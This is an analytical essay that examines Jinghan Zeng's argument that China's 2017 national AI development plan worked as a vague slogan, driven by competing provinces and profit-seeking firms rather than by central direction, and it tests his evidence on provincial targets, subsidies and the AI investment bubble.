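# Jinghan Zeng on the fragmented implementation of China's national AI strategy

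## The 2017 plan, how it was read abroad, and the ideas Zeng brought to it

Jinghan Zeng is a political scientist at City University of Hong Kong who writes on Chinese politics, foreign policy and the geopolitics of artificial intelligence. He argues that China's 2017 national AI plan, which many foreign analysts saw as a master plan directed from Beijing, is a vague slogan that local governments and companies use for their own purposes. He therefore thinks outsiders overestimate both Beijing's ability to coordinate the country and the geopolitical threat from Chinese AI.

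Zeng made the case in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), an article published in the journal Global Policy in 2021, and restated it in a 2022 book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. He comes from mainland China, earned his doctorate at the University of Warwick and worked for the United Nations in New York before his academic career. He was previously a professor at Lancaster University, where he also directed the Confucius Institute, part of a network of Chinese state-backed language and culture centers. Much of his earlier work examined the phrases Chinese leaders use to present their foreign policy, and he applied the same method to AI.

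### The plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. Sixteen months earlier, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

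The drafters set three steps, given here as they stand in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a group of China specialists.

| Target year | Where China should stand | AI core industry, more than | AI-related industry, more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | 150 billion yuan | 1,000 billion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5,000 billion yuan |
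| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | 1,000 billion yuan | 10,000 billion yuan |

Roughly, the core industry covers general-purpose work such as deep learning, chips and computer vision, and the related industry covers products built on it, such as smart vehicles and robots. Ding calls the line between them fuzzy. The yuan figures refer to gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final users, so they are larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. One market research firm put the industry's output at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target meant a tenfold rise in three years.

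The plan's basic principles provide support for reading it as either centrally directed or market-led. One cites the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The next, "Market-Dominant", has companies choose the technical approach and lead on product standards, while the government limits itself to planning, policy support and regulation.

### The top-down reading

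The 2030 goal got most of the attention abroad. Eric Schmidt, Google's longtime chief executive, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, as Matt Sheehan recounts in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The ambition seemed to have funding behind it, since Chinese AI equity investment reached 48 percent of the global total in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

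Most commentators called the Chinese approach "top-down", meaning that Beijing sets the goal and how to reach it, and lower levels carry out the plan. The better analysts among them doubted that the system was efficient. Ives and Holzmann, writing in 2018 for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, conceded that it risked waste but argued, in a passage Zeng quotes, that it "mobilizes massive amounts of capital and labor towards a specific target". This argument is serious because, if success in AI goes to whoever spends and hires the most, a government that can direct a country's resources to it may succeed even after wasting a large share of them.

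Four other analysts explained the mechanism in MERICS's *Europe's AI strategy is no match for China's drive for global dominance*, also from 2018. They wrote that Beijing's benchmarks led provinces and cities to try to outbid one another (Tianjin alone planned a fund of 100 billion yuan), which rallied officials, academics and industry behind one mission. They thus saw competition among local governments as the way the top-down system works. Zenglein and Kärnfelt (2018), in *MERICS Economic Indicators*, likewise described the rush of provincial AI plans as part of a "top-down approach", although they noted that the provinces' combined targets exceeded the national ones.

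In the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), Sayler told the US Congress that most analysts saw a distinct advantage in China's "unified, whole-of-government effort". Sayler attributed this to the few boundaries between Chinese companies, university laboratories, the military and the central government, which let Beijing steer research directly and use technology developed for civilians. Amy Webb went further in *The Big Nine* (2019), describing China's AI push as part of a coordinated attempt to build a new world order under Xi Jinping and contrasting it with America, where market forces and consumerism drive AI.

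Zeng answers these authors as if they all held the same view, which makes his case look slightly stronger than it is. Webb makes a claim about Xi's purpose, and evidence that provinces and firms are pursuing growth counts against the idea that they are all working towards it. That evidence is much weaker against Ives and Holzmann, whose article was about local governments. Zeng also quotes only half of Sayler's sentence. In the November 2019 version, Sayler went on to report that many analysts also see shortcomings, including inefficient and often corrupt funding and a tendency to overinvest beyond what the market can absorb.

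The cruder version has still persisted. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) were still arguing against the view that Chinese AI governance is comprehensive and top-down. In February 2026, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* challenged the familiar contrast between freewheeling American innovation and a tightly controlled Chinese state plan.

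### Earlier dissent

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) objected before Zeng did, pointing out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

Zeng draws most on Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding listed four myths about Chinese AI, and Zeng's article centers on two of them. One was that planning began with the State Council in 2017, when local governments and companies had already started. The other was that China's approach is top-down and monolithic. Ding argued that ministries, private companies, academic laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, though he said the central government had "an important guiding role". He also doubted that China was winning. On an index he built from hardware, data, research and commercial activity, China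 scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, which he presented as a rough first estimate.

Sheehan's essay is the best early account of how such a plan can get people to act without ordering them to. Because private firms were leading AI development, Beijing issued what Sheehan calls a "wish list" of hundreds of desired items, from maritime robots to smart fisheries, with little on how to get them. Observers tended to compare the plan with China's high-speed rail network, but officials designed that network and state-owned companies built most of it, with the central government spending around $360 billion over a decade on 13,670 miles of track. The Communist Party's system for promoting officials gave them a reason to act on the AI list. A mayor who wanted to stand out could pick items from it and support them through subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects. A development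 zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software.

Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars to be lost to waste and corruption. He thought that leaders in Beijing expected this too and considered the goal worth the losses. He also identified some parts of the effort as top-down: the drive for Chinese-made AI chips, the military directives and the choice of four companies as an official "national team".

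Sheehan's account sits somewhere between the two camps: Beijing writes the list and controls the promotions, and local officials choose what to do. Zeng makes a stronger claim. By "bottom-up" he means that policy ideas start with local governments and rise to the center. Local discretion in carrying out the plan does not establish that the plan originated that way. Ding was also more guarded in his later work. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, he noted that local governments' share of public spending on science and technology had risen from 48 percent in 2007–2011 to 59 percent in 2015–2016, but he warned against overstating the scale and success of what those governments were doing in AI.

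### Fragmented authoritarianism and Chinese-style federalism

Zeng added several theories that China specialists had held for decades but that, he complains, international relations scholars had mostly failed to absorb.

The oldest is *fragmented authoritarianism*, which goes back to work by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg in 1988. China is a one-party state, but its policies come out of bargaining among ministries, provinces and other bodies with their own interests. AI policy is a small example. In 2016 four central agencies shared the mandate to advance the AI industry. A year later the State Council's plan called for an implementation office under only one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology. In December 2017 one of the others, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its own three-year action plan. Ding reads this as the start of a turf war.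 It could also be ordinary division of labor, since the ministry presented its plan as a way of carrying out the State Council's.

*Chinese-style federalism* describes how China's provinces and other localities compete as if they were separate economies, for workers and capital as well as for Beijing's favor. The market reforms that began in the late 1970s made local governments responsible for growth in their own territory and reduced the central government's control over the economy. China still has no separation of powers or popular elections of the kind that federalism usually involves. Many economists credit this arrangement with the country's growth, but Zeng stresses that local governments focused on their own growth have little reason to think about China's position in the world and are hard for the center to direct.

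Most of the studies Zeng cites here date from the 1990s and 2000s, before Xi came to power. Zenglein and Kärnfelt observed in April 2018 that the Party had just centralized power further and extended its hold on the economy. Zeng's argument therefore needs newer evidence that a theory drawn from a period of looser control still applies.

The third idea is policy experimentation, in which local governments try out policies and Beijing adopts the ones that work. Zeng's example is talent policy. Cities such as Wuxi, in eastern China, tried to attract Chinese people living overseas to come back and start companies there. Rival cities copied and adapted the scheme, and the central government eventually turned it into national policy. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has pointed out that Beijing benefits from this arrangement because local governments carry the risk and the cost, and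 take the blame when an experiment fails. But Beijing also decides which experiments become national policy.

### How a slogan works

Zeng combines these ideas in what he calls slogan politics, the subject of his 2020 book. *“Digital Silk Road” as a Slogan Instead of a Grand Strategy* (Cheng and Zeng, 2023) defines a slogan as a short, distinct political phrase used to focus attention and urge people to act.

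Beijing first issues a deliberately vague phrase so that very different places can each use it. This is close to normal practice, since State Council plans tend to set a general direction and leave the concrete steps to ministries and local governments, as DigiChina explains in *AI Politics Is Local*. Local leaders then take up the phrase with enthusiasm, much of which Zeng regards as a show of loyalty that commits nobody to anything in particular. Next they attach the phrase to projects they want anyway and compete for central money and approval. Observers abroad see every province repeating the same words and conclude that the whole country is working toward the same goal.

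Zeng worked this out in a 2019 article with Lee Jones on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas investment and infrastructure. Xi launched it in speeches in Kazakhstan and Indonesia in September and October 2013, as a land route through Central Asia and a sea route through Southeast Asia. The phrase was vague enough for its scope to keep growing. In 2013 it covered the countries around China, in 2014 it took in Eastern Europe and Africa, and by 2015 it had no geographical limit. Provinces and state-owned companies added their own projects, partly because China was producing more steel than it could use and construction abroad might absorb the surplus. Jones and Zeng saw continuous bargaining in which nominal subordinates could "influence, interpret or even ignore central policy", sometimes with results that damaged China's own diplomacy. Many Western authors instead described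 the initiative as a well-planned grand strategy.

The AI plan fits this model less neatly. "Belt and Road" began as a phrase and became a program later, whereas the 2017 plan runs to thousands of words and sets dated targets. Sheehan found it far more specific than China's recent five-year plans, at times even stating how accurate an AI system should be. Zeng's description holds if it refers to means, since the State Council was precise about what it wanted but offered little on how to achieve it. The model is also hard to test. If a province's enthusiasm for a slogan counts as performance and its indifference counts as autonomy, almost any behavior confirms the theory. Testing it requires independent evidence of what local governments wanted and when they began to want it. Zeng's 2021 article draws that evidence from provincial AI plans.

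Cheng and Zeng later applied the method to the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road that deals with networks, data and online commerce. State-owned builders had dominated the original initiative, and private technology firms wanted to join. Jack Ma of Alibaba said publicly in 2017 that the Belt and Road needed companies like his. According to Cheng and Zeng, such firms then defined the new phrase around their own business plans, so corporate interests shaped its meaning more than any plan from Beijing did.

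Later research on 31 central and 130 provincial documents supports the claim that the Digital Silk Road was never a coherent strategy, but identifies provinces rather than companies as the main actors. There is little sign that technology firms considered the slogan when making decisions about foreign markets. Provincial governments did use it, chiefly to justify digital projects at home, but gained little from it. Guangxi, a poorer region on the Vietnamese border, promoted an "information harbor" to link China with Southeast Asia. The State Council approved the project in 2016 and central planners called it a model, but central funding did not follow. By 2021 the regional government was still looking for investors and had not found any Southeast Asian partners.

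## Zeng's 2021 case that local governments and firms drive the plan

Zeng first argues that Beijing did not set the direction for AI because many provincial plans came before the national plan of July 2017. He cites a count by Iyiou, a Chinese technology news site, in which ten provincial-level units issued 11 AI plans in 2015 and seven issued 9 more in 2016. Three units appear in both years, so the 20 plans came from 14 of China's 31 provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run cities.

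All 14 published further AI plans after July 2017. Zeng thinks many of these continued earlier plans under a new label, which let a province appear to answer Beijing's call and collect central money for work it had already started. He calls this "old wine in a new bottle". In his view the central government did little more than turn existing local initiatives into national policy.

### Whether the provinces moved first

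The weak point in Zeng's case is that it starts in July 2017, when Beijing had already been promoting much of the same technology for two years. In May 2015 the State Council published *Made in China 2025*, a program for upgrading the country's factories that emphasized smart manufacturing. The program did not mention AI by name, but AI technologies were at its core, according to *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study by the consultancy DEVELOPMENT Solutions for the European Commission. In the same year the State Council's Internet Plus program listed AI among 11 growth sectors. It was the first long-term central plan to do so, according to Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*.

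The one early provincial plan that Zeng names fits this central timetable. He writes that Guangdong announced a plan for intelligent manufacturing in February 2016, after years of preparation. The province seems to have acted sooner. In August 2015 the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, in *Commercial Information Circular No. 764/2015* (2015), told businesses that Guangdong had issued such a plan on July 23, which was still 11 weeks after Made in China 2025. Guangdong's provincial government (2015) also published a document on carrying out the national program, with smart manufacturing as its main direction. In December the province's Economic and Information Commission (2015) cited Made in China 2025 as a basis for its robotics plan, which aimed to get 1,950 manufacturers using industrial robots by the end of 2017. On the east coast, Jiangsu's party committee and government (2015)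 acted faster, issuing their own version of Made in China 2025 after 26 days.

Citations like these are poor evidence of motive. Zeng's theory of slogan politics predicts that a province will cite Beijing whatever its own reasons, and officials who produced a plan in 26 days had presumably started before the national program came out. Still, plans framed as carrying out a central program can't show that the provinces led.

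Zeng also uses a Tsinghua University report to trace the earliest provincial plans to 2009, and says that many preceded the central government's 2012 Internet of Things policy. The comparison with that policy suggests that these early plans dealt largely with connected devices. But Ding dates central support for AI to a State Council science program of February 2006, before any of these plans.

The number of local AI plans depends on what counts as one. Zenglein and Kärnfelt found that 18 provinces and municipalities had an AI plan by mid-April 2018. Seven months later DEVELOPMENT Solutions found only 13, so the two teams must have used different definitions. Iyiou's figure of 20 early plans is uncertain for the same reason. Zeng uses a smart-manufacturing plan as his example, which suggests that he accepts a broad definition.

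In January 2021, six weeks after the date on his manuscript, Zeng told Chatham House, a London think tank, that 2017 was "the pivotal year" and that provincial investment before then had been "minimal". The interview was published as Horton and Zeng's *Can China become the AI superpower?* (2021). It does not strictly contradict the article, because 14 provinces could have written 20 plans and spent very little on them. But the article describes the national plan as Beijing's recognition of "existing successful initiatives", and the State Council is unlikely to have seen minimal efforts as successes it should copy.

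In his essay for Nesta, Ding named Hangzhou and Hefei as cities that adopted AI policies before the national government acted, and Tianjin announced its AI fund a month before the State Council's plan. But Zeng doesn't show how any local idea about AI reached Beijing, and he describes no path like the one by which Wuxi's talent scheme became national policy. Other authors describe paths through central institutions. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed a program called Artificial Intelligence 2.0, which the central government added to its list of scientific "megaprojects" in February 2017, and experts from across the central bureaucracy drafted the July plan, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*.

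Local governments were active before the 2017 plan, and some probably did relabel old projects, but this does not show that the plan itself came from local governments and firms. Zeng's relabeling claim would also be stronger if he had compared an old plan with its successor. The provinces' later documents are consistent with either central or local actors driving the plan. For example, Jiangsu's Economic and Information Commission (2018) presented its AI policy as a way to carry out the State Council's plan, and in the same paragraph aimed to gain a first-mover advantage for the province.

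### Bidding for the same companies

Zeng has much better evidence that local governments competed with one another. He reports that almost every province advertised a similar package of tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to the same investors, companies and specialists. He also cites an estimate that China was short of more than five million qualified AI workers.

The details in DEVELOPMENT Solutions' study support Zeng's argument. Shanghai planned a 100 billion yuan AI fund with other investors and was already running a smaller grant program, which gave 308 million yuan to 45 projects in 2017. One recipient was iFlytek, a speech-recognition company based in Hefei, in Anhui province. Minhang, a Shanghai district, offered foreign and returning entrepreneurs up to 1 million yuan to register a start-up and up to 500,000 yuan for housing, if they worked in the district. Beijing planned to spend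 13.8 billion yuan on an AI park in its western suburbs with room for 400 companies. The whole city had 395 AI companies at the time, about 40 percent of the national total.

Some of this is waste for the country as a whole. A company that moves from Hefei to Shanghai for a subsidy adds nothing to China's AI capacity, though the subsidy may persuade someone else to start a company. One of Zeng's interviewees, an AI expert at a Chinese university, thought the national plan could help prevent disorder but said local governments mostly engaged in "irrational competition driven by GDP targets".

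Local governments' rivalry extended to conferences. In 2018 at least eight places held a high-profile AI event: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing, Guangdong, Sichuan, Guizhou and Nanjing. They competed for the same few speakers, above all Jack Ma of Alibaba, Robin Li of Baidu and Ma Huateng of Tencent.

The central government contributed to this competition, however. The science ministry organized Shanghai's conference together with the city government, as DigiChina reported, and more than 170,000 people attended the first one. The ministry also worked with Beijing's city government to set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in November 2018. The following year the central government began naming national AI pilot zones, first Beijing and then Shanghai, with another 18 planned by 2023. DigiChina describes the pattern as "top-down directives and bottom-up execution". Analysts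 at MERICS had already treated local rivalry as a way for the central government to achieve its goals. Zeng's account of tax breaks and conferences is consistent with that view, but it is evidence against the idea that local governments worked together.

### Adding up the targets

For the article's most concrete evidence, Zeng added up the provincial targets for the size of the AI industry in 2020 and compared the totals with the State Council's. All figures are in billions of yuan.

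| Provincial-level unit | AI core industry | AI-related industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 | no figure |
| Beijing | 50 | 500 |
| Zhejiang (target for 2022) | 50 | 500 |
| Guangdong | 50 | 300 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 300 |
| Anhui | 15 | 100 |
| Hunan (target for 2021) | 10 | 100 |
| Fujian | no figure | 100 |
| Liaoning | 6 | 40 |
| Jilin | 5 | 40 |
| Heilongjiang | 5 | no figure |
| Guangxi | 3 | 20 |
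| **Total** | **344** | **2,000** |
| **Total without Zhejiang and Hunan** | **284** | **1,400** |
| **National target for 2020** | **150** | **1,000** |

By Zeng's totals, the provinces' targets add up to more than twice the national target for the core industry and exactly twice the target for related industry. But he includes Zhejiang and Hunan, whose targets were for later years, and mentions the difference only in his notes. Without those two provinces, the core total is 1.9 times the national target and the related total is 1.4 times. The related total falls more because Zhejiang alone accounts for a quarter of Zeng's original figure.

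The excess is still large after this correction. Shanghai and Sichuan together would have met the national core target, and the corrected sums leave out more than two-thirds of China's provincial-level units. A separate count by Qianzhan, a Chinese research firm, also exceeds the national targets, with 429 billion yuan for the core industry across 12 units and 1,715 billion yuan for the related industry across 10.

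If Beijing had divided a national quota among the provinces, their targets would have added up to roughly the national target, so the actual totals are good evidence that it did not. They are weaker evidence that the provinces disobeyed, because the State Council set its targets as minimums and had no reason to object if a province promised more. DEVELOPMENT Solutions found that most provincial strategies also copied the national timetable of 2020, 2025 and 2030, so local governments took the framework from Beijing even though they chose their own numbers.

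Zeng considers the local targets grossly inflated, with good reason. An estimate he cites put the entire core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019, a fifth of even the corrected total, and most forecasts for 2020 were far below 150 billion. He connects the inflated targets to local officials' habit of exaggerating their GDP. Both practices make an official look good, but the comparison is a little unfair because an ambitious target is only a promise, not a false report of past results.

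An interviewee quoted in Zeng's notes thought the figures did not deserve so much attention. Officials had to reach a set standard for poverty relief, but for AI "there is no pass line", and the size of the industry depended on how one calculated it. This supports Zeng's view that the plan worked as a slogan. It also makes his sums less informative about what provinces were trying to build, because provinces could freely raise figures that nobody would check.

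### Profit-seeking companies

Zeng also argues that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu led China's AI development because they expected to profit from it, and that entrepreneurs created digital payments and bike-sharing without state instructions or state money. He calls this bottom-up as well, but this use of the term is broader than his own definition, which concerns policy ideas that travel from local governments to the central one. A company could develop a product for sale even under a plan that came entirely from Beijing.

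Zeng's argument is sound as a claim about who did the work. In October 2017 Alibaba announced that it would invest $15 billion in research laboratories in China and abroad. A year later the science ministry opened the first round of its AI megaproject, with 870 million yuan (roughly $125 million) for up to 39 projects. Alibaba's figure was about 120 times larger, though it also covered other fields, such as quantum computing.

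The companies mostly needed permission from the state. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. DEVELOPMENT Solutions judged regulatory help the most valuable. Beijing's city government let Baidu test driverless cars on its streets before anyone else, and Alibaba got the authority to control traffic lights and plan bus routes in Hangzhou. Companies also influenced policy. When the industry ministry wrote its three-year AI plan in 2017, it brought in 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators. Ding takes this as a sign of the government's strong guiding role, though it also gave the companies a say in their own targets.

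In comments to Chatham House, Zeng described the relationship between companies and the government quite differently. He said companies like Alibaba and Baidu had to work very closely with the government to keep developing AI, and would suffer serious consequences if they did not. He also contrasted China with the West's market-based approach, saying the Chinese model "puts the burden of innovation on the government's own resources". In the article, he complains about analysts who draw this same contrast, and he credits the success of Chinese AI to market forces. Companies can pursue profit while depending on official favor, but the article discusses profit much more.

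### Why Beijing allowed it

If local competition was so disorderly, Beijing might have been expected to step in. Zeng gives two reasons why it did not.

Zeng writes that the central government was itself divided, and that four agencies "fought to assert their power" over AI policy: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body), the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Ding, whom he cites, wrote that agencies had "begun to compete for authority over AI policy" and expected the infighting to continue. But the four had already issued a joint AI plan in May 2016 to carry out the State Council's Internet Plus program, according to the opening lines of *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

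The 2017 plan's implementation office was placed under the science ministry, which some analysts saw as a bureaucratic maneuver. If so, it seems to have worked, since the Carnegie Endowment names that ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020. The office soon included 15 bodies, among them the planning commission, the industry ministry and parts of the military. Its size could mean that Beijing was coordinating its agencies or that none of them would agree to be left out. Agencies can also compete to run a policy while agreeing on its purpose. Triolo and Goodrich observed in early 2018 that Xi's personal interest had made AI politically important, and that officials in many national and local bodies were already acting on the plan.

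Zeng's other reason is that Beijing had little wish to intervene. The Party's legitimacy rests heavily on economic growth, and the Party learned from the failures of the Mao era that central planning does not produce growth. The State Council stated its AI goals in yuan. Zeng concludes that the AI economy was the primary goal and geopolitical influence an "add-on", so it made sense to let localities and companies compete under what is known as Chinese-style federalism. Ding also saw economic benefit as the main immediate motive.

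The distribution of money fits this account. Besides the 870 million yuan for the megaproject, the national science foundation spent nearly 700 million in 2018 through the department that covers AI and automation. Together these sums are less than 2 percent of the fund Shanghai was planning. This comparison makes Zeng's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Shanghai's fund was still a plan and depended on outside investors. The central government had also put more than 60 billion yuan into venture funds for technology in general, and an unknown part of that went to AI. It also took an active role in some areas. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to develop AI chips with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40.

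Zeng's ranking of economic growth above geopolitical power is harder to defend. He quotes Xi describing AI as a strategic means for China to take the initiative in global technological competition, and insisting that core technologies be "firmly in our own hands". The drafters of the 2017 plan also listed international competition first among their reasons for it, before new industries and national security. Zeng grants that geopolitical thinking shaped the strategy, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that global geopolitical factors are "largely irrelevant". He also says that Beijing needs a strong AI economy to become a leading AI power. Growth could then just as well be a means to power, and targets in yuan would look the same either way.

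Zeng's argument works better for local governments than for the central government. A mayor who offered cheap rent to a robotics company could be thinking only of local growth, whatever Xi wanted from AI, and Khanal and colleagues later found that provincial policies did put the local economy first. In *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Beijing's Haidian district presented its bid for top talent as a way to carry out national policy. Zeng's account of local motives explains such documents well, but it does not show that the central government had the same priorities.

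### What the evidence consists of

Zeng took most of his evidence from public announcements and other people's summaries of them. The count of early plans comes from Iyiou and the 2009 date from Tsinghua. He compiled the target figures himself from public information, and at least some are accurate, since China Banking News reported the same numbers for Anhui. The announcements show what governments were willing to promise, but Zeng does not check how much any province spent, which companies it attracted or whether it met its target. He finished the manuscript in December 2020, too early for final figures on the first deadline.

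Zeng also draws on fieldwork in China, but very little of it appears in the article. He includes two interview quotations and attributes each to a university-based AI expert he interviewed on March 26, 2020, possibly the same person. He quotes no provincial official and nobody from an AI company. This matters most for his claim that local actors have "little awareness" of geopolitics, which is about what officials and executives were thinking. He infers it from the incentives they faced and the subsidies they advertised.

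## Waste, the AI bubble and what Zeng concluded about Western fears

Zeng thinks the vagueness that made the AI plan easy to adopt also made it wasteful. AI had no firm definition, and Zeng quotes Ding's complaint that the term covered anything "from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms". This gave companies that wanted subsidies an incentive to call their products AI, and local officials who had promised a large AI industry had little reason to object.

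Public funding thus depended more on the AI label than on the technology itself. Provinces competing for the same companies could also end up paying for the same thing. Investors also pushed up salaries and company valuations, while many start-ups struggled to turn their technology into products that sold. Zeng concludes that growth without real demand was unsustainable and did not help China's long-term competitiveness.

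The consultancy Deloitte (2018), in its *White Paper on China's AI Industry*, supports part of this account. Deloitte describes a race between regions, driven by policy and capital, in which local governments built AI parks so fast that some were hollow and short of skilled staff. But it is less pessimistic about demand, reporting that businesses and government offices knew what they wanted from AI, mainly greater efficiency. Most AI companies sold to them because the technology was not yet good enough for the consumer market. Some of that demand came from the state, so it is hard to say how much would have existed without the push for AI.

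### How good the evidence of a bubble is

Zeng quotes the same white paper's claim that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to get subsidies. This is a loose estimate. Deloitte put the number of AI companies in China at more than 1,000, so about 100 would be real if 90 percent were fake, and about ten if 99 percent were. Deloitte's own map of the industry names more than 100 companies.

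Zeng cites a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and the founder of an investment fund, who each said that 90 percent of AI products on the Chinese market were not real AI. His references also include a 2018 news story in which an investor warned of a day of reckoning for 90 percent of AI start-ups. These people probably meant "most". The Shanghai researcher counted smart speakers as fake AI, while Deloitte lists them among the ways AI was making consumers' lives easier. AI was loosely defined, which let companies exaggerate and also makes it hard to say how many of them did.

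The figures on financing look more reliable. According to a report Zeng cites, investment in Chinese AI companies fell 34.8 percent, from 148.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 96.7 billion in 2019. Verdict (2019), a technology news site, reported a separate count by the China Money Network that also showed a decline, though the amounts differ a good deal.

| Count | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
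| Zeng's source | no figure | 148.5 billion yuan | 96.7 billion yuan |
| Deloitte | 75.4 billion yuan | 152.7 billion yuan (first half) | no figure |
| Verdict | no figure | $15.7 billion | $5.6 billion (first half) |

Deloitte reports more investment in the first six months of 2018 than Zeng's source does for the whole year. Its white paper also gives a 2017 total of $27.7 billion, more than twice the 75.4 billion yuan in its own chart. Investment almost certainly fell in 2019, but these discrepancies make the exact percentage unreliable. The 2019 figure is still higher than the 2017 figure in Deloitte's chart, which suggests that investors were pulling back after an exceptional year rather than abandoning the industry.

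Zeng adds that 336 technology start-ups closed in 2019, during what people in the industry called a "capital winter". He doesn't say how many start-ups there were or how many close in a normal year. The figure also covers technology companies in general. If the whole sector was short of money, fake AI and vague slogans can explain only some of the fall.

His estimate of 57 billion yuan for the AI core industry in 2019 needs similar caution. The Chinese market research firm iResearch (2019) published the same figure in June of that year as a forecast, up from 25 billion in 2018. It projected that the industry would pass 150 billion yuan in 2022, two years after the State Council's deadline. The official targets were too high, but such fast growth is poor evidence of an industry in trouble.

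Wu Jianfeng, a senior official at an innovation fund belonging to China's largest state investment company, called AI companies overvalued, according to the policy briefing *State innovation fund*. He worried that inflated expectations would make it harder for start-ups to raise their next round of funding. The evidence supports Zeng's claim that there was a bubble and that some companies abused the AI label. It doesn't show how much public money they wasted, because none of these figures measures subsidies.

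### From fragmentation to a smaller threat

Zeng uses this picture of waste and rivalry to argue that foreign governments had less to fear than they thought. The argument runs as follows:

1. Local governments and companies pursue their own economic gain and pay little attention to geopolitics.
2. Beijing therefore can't steer them toward a single strategic objective.
3. Foreign analysts who assume that it can have therefore exaggerated both China's progress in AI and the geopolitical threat.
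4. The resulting alarm is unnecessary, and it harms international cooperation on AI from which everyone could benefit.

He also objects to the policy advice based on the top-down reading. Some analysts believed that a unified master plan gave China an advantage and urged the United States to adopt a similar one, but if Zeng is right, China had no such plan. He cites a 2018 report in Defense One, an American defense news outlet, on lawmakers and experts who wanted a national AI strategy.

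This is the most useful part of his argument, and it doesn't depend on the rest. Even someone who considers Chinese AI a serious threat can accept that vague targets and competing subsidies are a bad model. But this isn't an argument against every national strategy, since a government might want one to pay for basic research or train more engineers, whatever China is doing.

The conclusion about the threat is harder to accept, partly because the bubble itself is evidence of Beijing's influence. Zeng writes that China's AI hype was perhaps the biggest in the world "thanks to China's high-profile state AI plans". If so, the central government could move a great deal of private money by publishing a document, though it had much less control over which companies received it. This supports Zeng's claim that Beijing was bad at steering, but he also says that analysts exaggerate its capacity to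 mobilize, and the bubble is evidence against that claim. The timing weakens this objection somewhat, because on Deloitte's figures AI investment had already quadrupled in 2015, two years before the plan, and barely changed in 2017.

In his interview with Horton for Chatham House, Zeng contrasted the Chinese model with the West's market-based one and blamed waste on the way Beijing mobilizes domestic actors with prominent announcements and ambitious targets. In the article, he attributes much of the waste to local rivalry and to companies exploiting a vague definition. Both accounts can be true if Beijing starts the rush and then loses control of it. But that explanation gives the central government a larger role than the article does, and it looks a lot like the top-down view of Ives and Holzmann.

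### Whether wasteful competition can still build strength

Poor coordination doesn't necessarily lead to poor results. Yang and Zhang, a management scholar and a law professor writing for Project Syndicate in 2026, agree with Zeng that top-down planning is a bad description of Chinese innovation, but they come to nearly the opposite conclusion about how powerful that innovation is.

They compare the Chinese state to a company that runs a platform. The state sets a direction, creates test zones, helps with procurement and coordinates standards, and private companies then compete fiercely. Many of these companies make little money, but the country still gains because competition lowers costs, builds supply chains and spreads the technology. Their examples are electric cars and solar power. BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest maker of electric vehicles during a price war at home that hurt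 its own profits. Many Chinese solar companies are struggling financially, yet China controls more than 80 percent of the solar panel supply chain.

In both examples, the third step of Zeng's argument does not follow from the second. BYD's success could matter strategically without anyone steering the company toward a strategic goal. A bubble can also have lasting benefits. The briefing that reported Wu's warning suggested that strong private interest in AI might bring better consolidation and less protection of local companies after the frenzy. Huang, in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, goes further and treats the "entrepreneurial spirit" of local governments as a key to China's success in AI, whereas Zeng sees much of the same behavior as disorderly competition.

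AI may not follow the path of solar panels, however. Yang and Zhang chose two industries in which the Chinese approach succeeded, and they admit that it also produces misguided investment and chronic overcapacity. In both industries, factories could drive down the price by making large volumes of similar goods. Leading-edge AI research depends more on scarce chips and specialists, and spreading those across a dozen rival provinces could seriously harm it. According to Deloitte, investors put only 6.8 billion yuan into basic AI components in 2015–2017, about 3 percent of all AI investment in those years.

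The answer depends partly on what countries are competing for. Yang and Zhang think the United States may well keep its lead if the goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and if whoever builds it first takes most of the gains. If the gains come from using cheap AI throughout the economy, China could benefit more, even with worse models. Zeng does not distinguish between these cases, but local duplication would hurt China badly in the first and might help it in the second, since every province that subsidizes AI also gives companies somewhere to use it.

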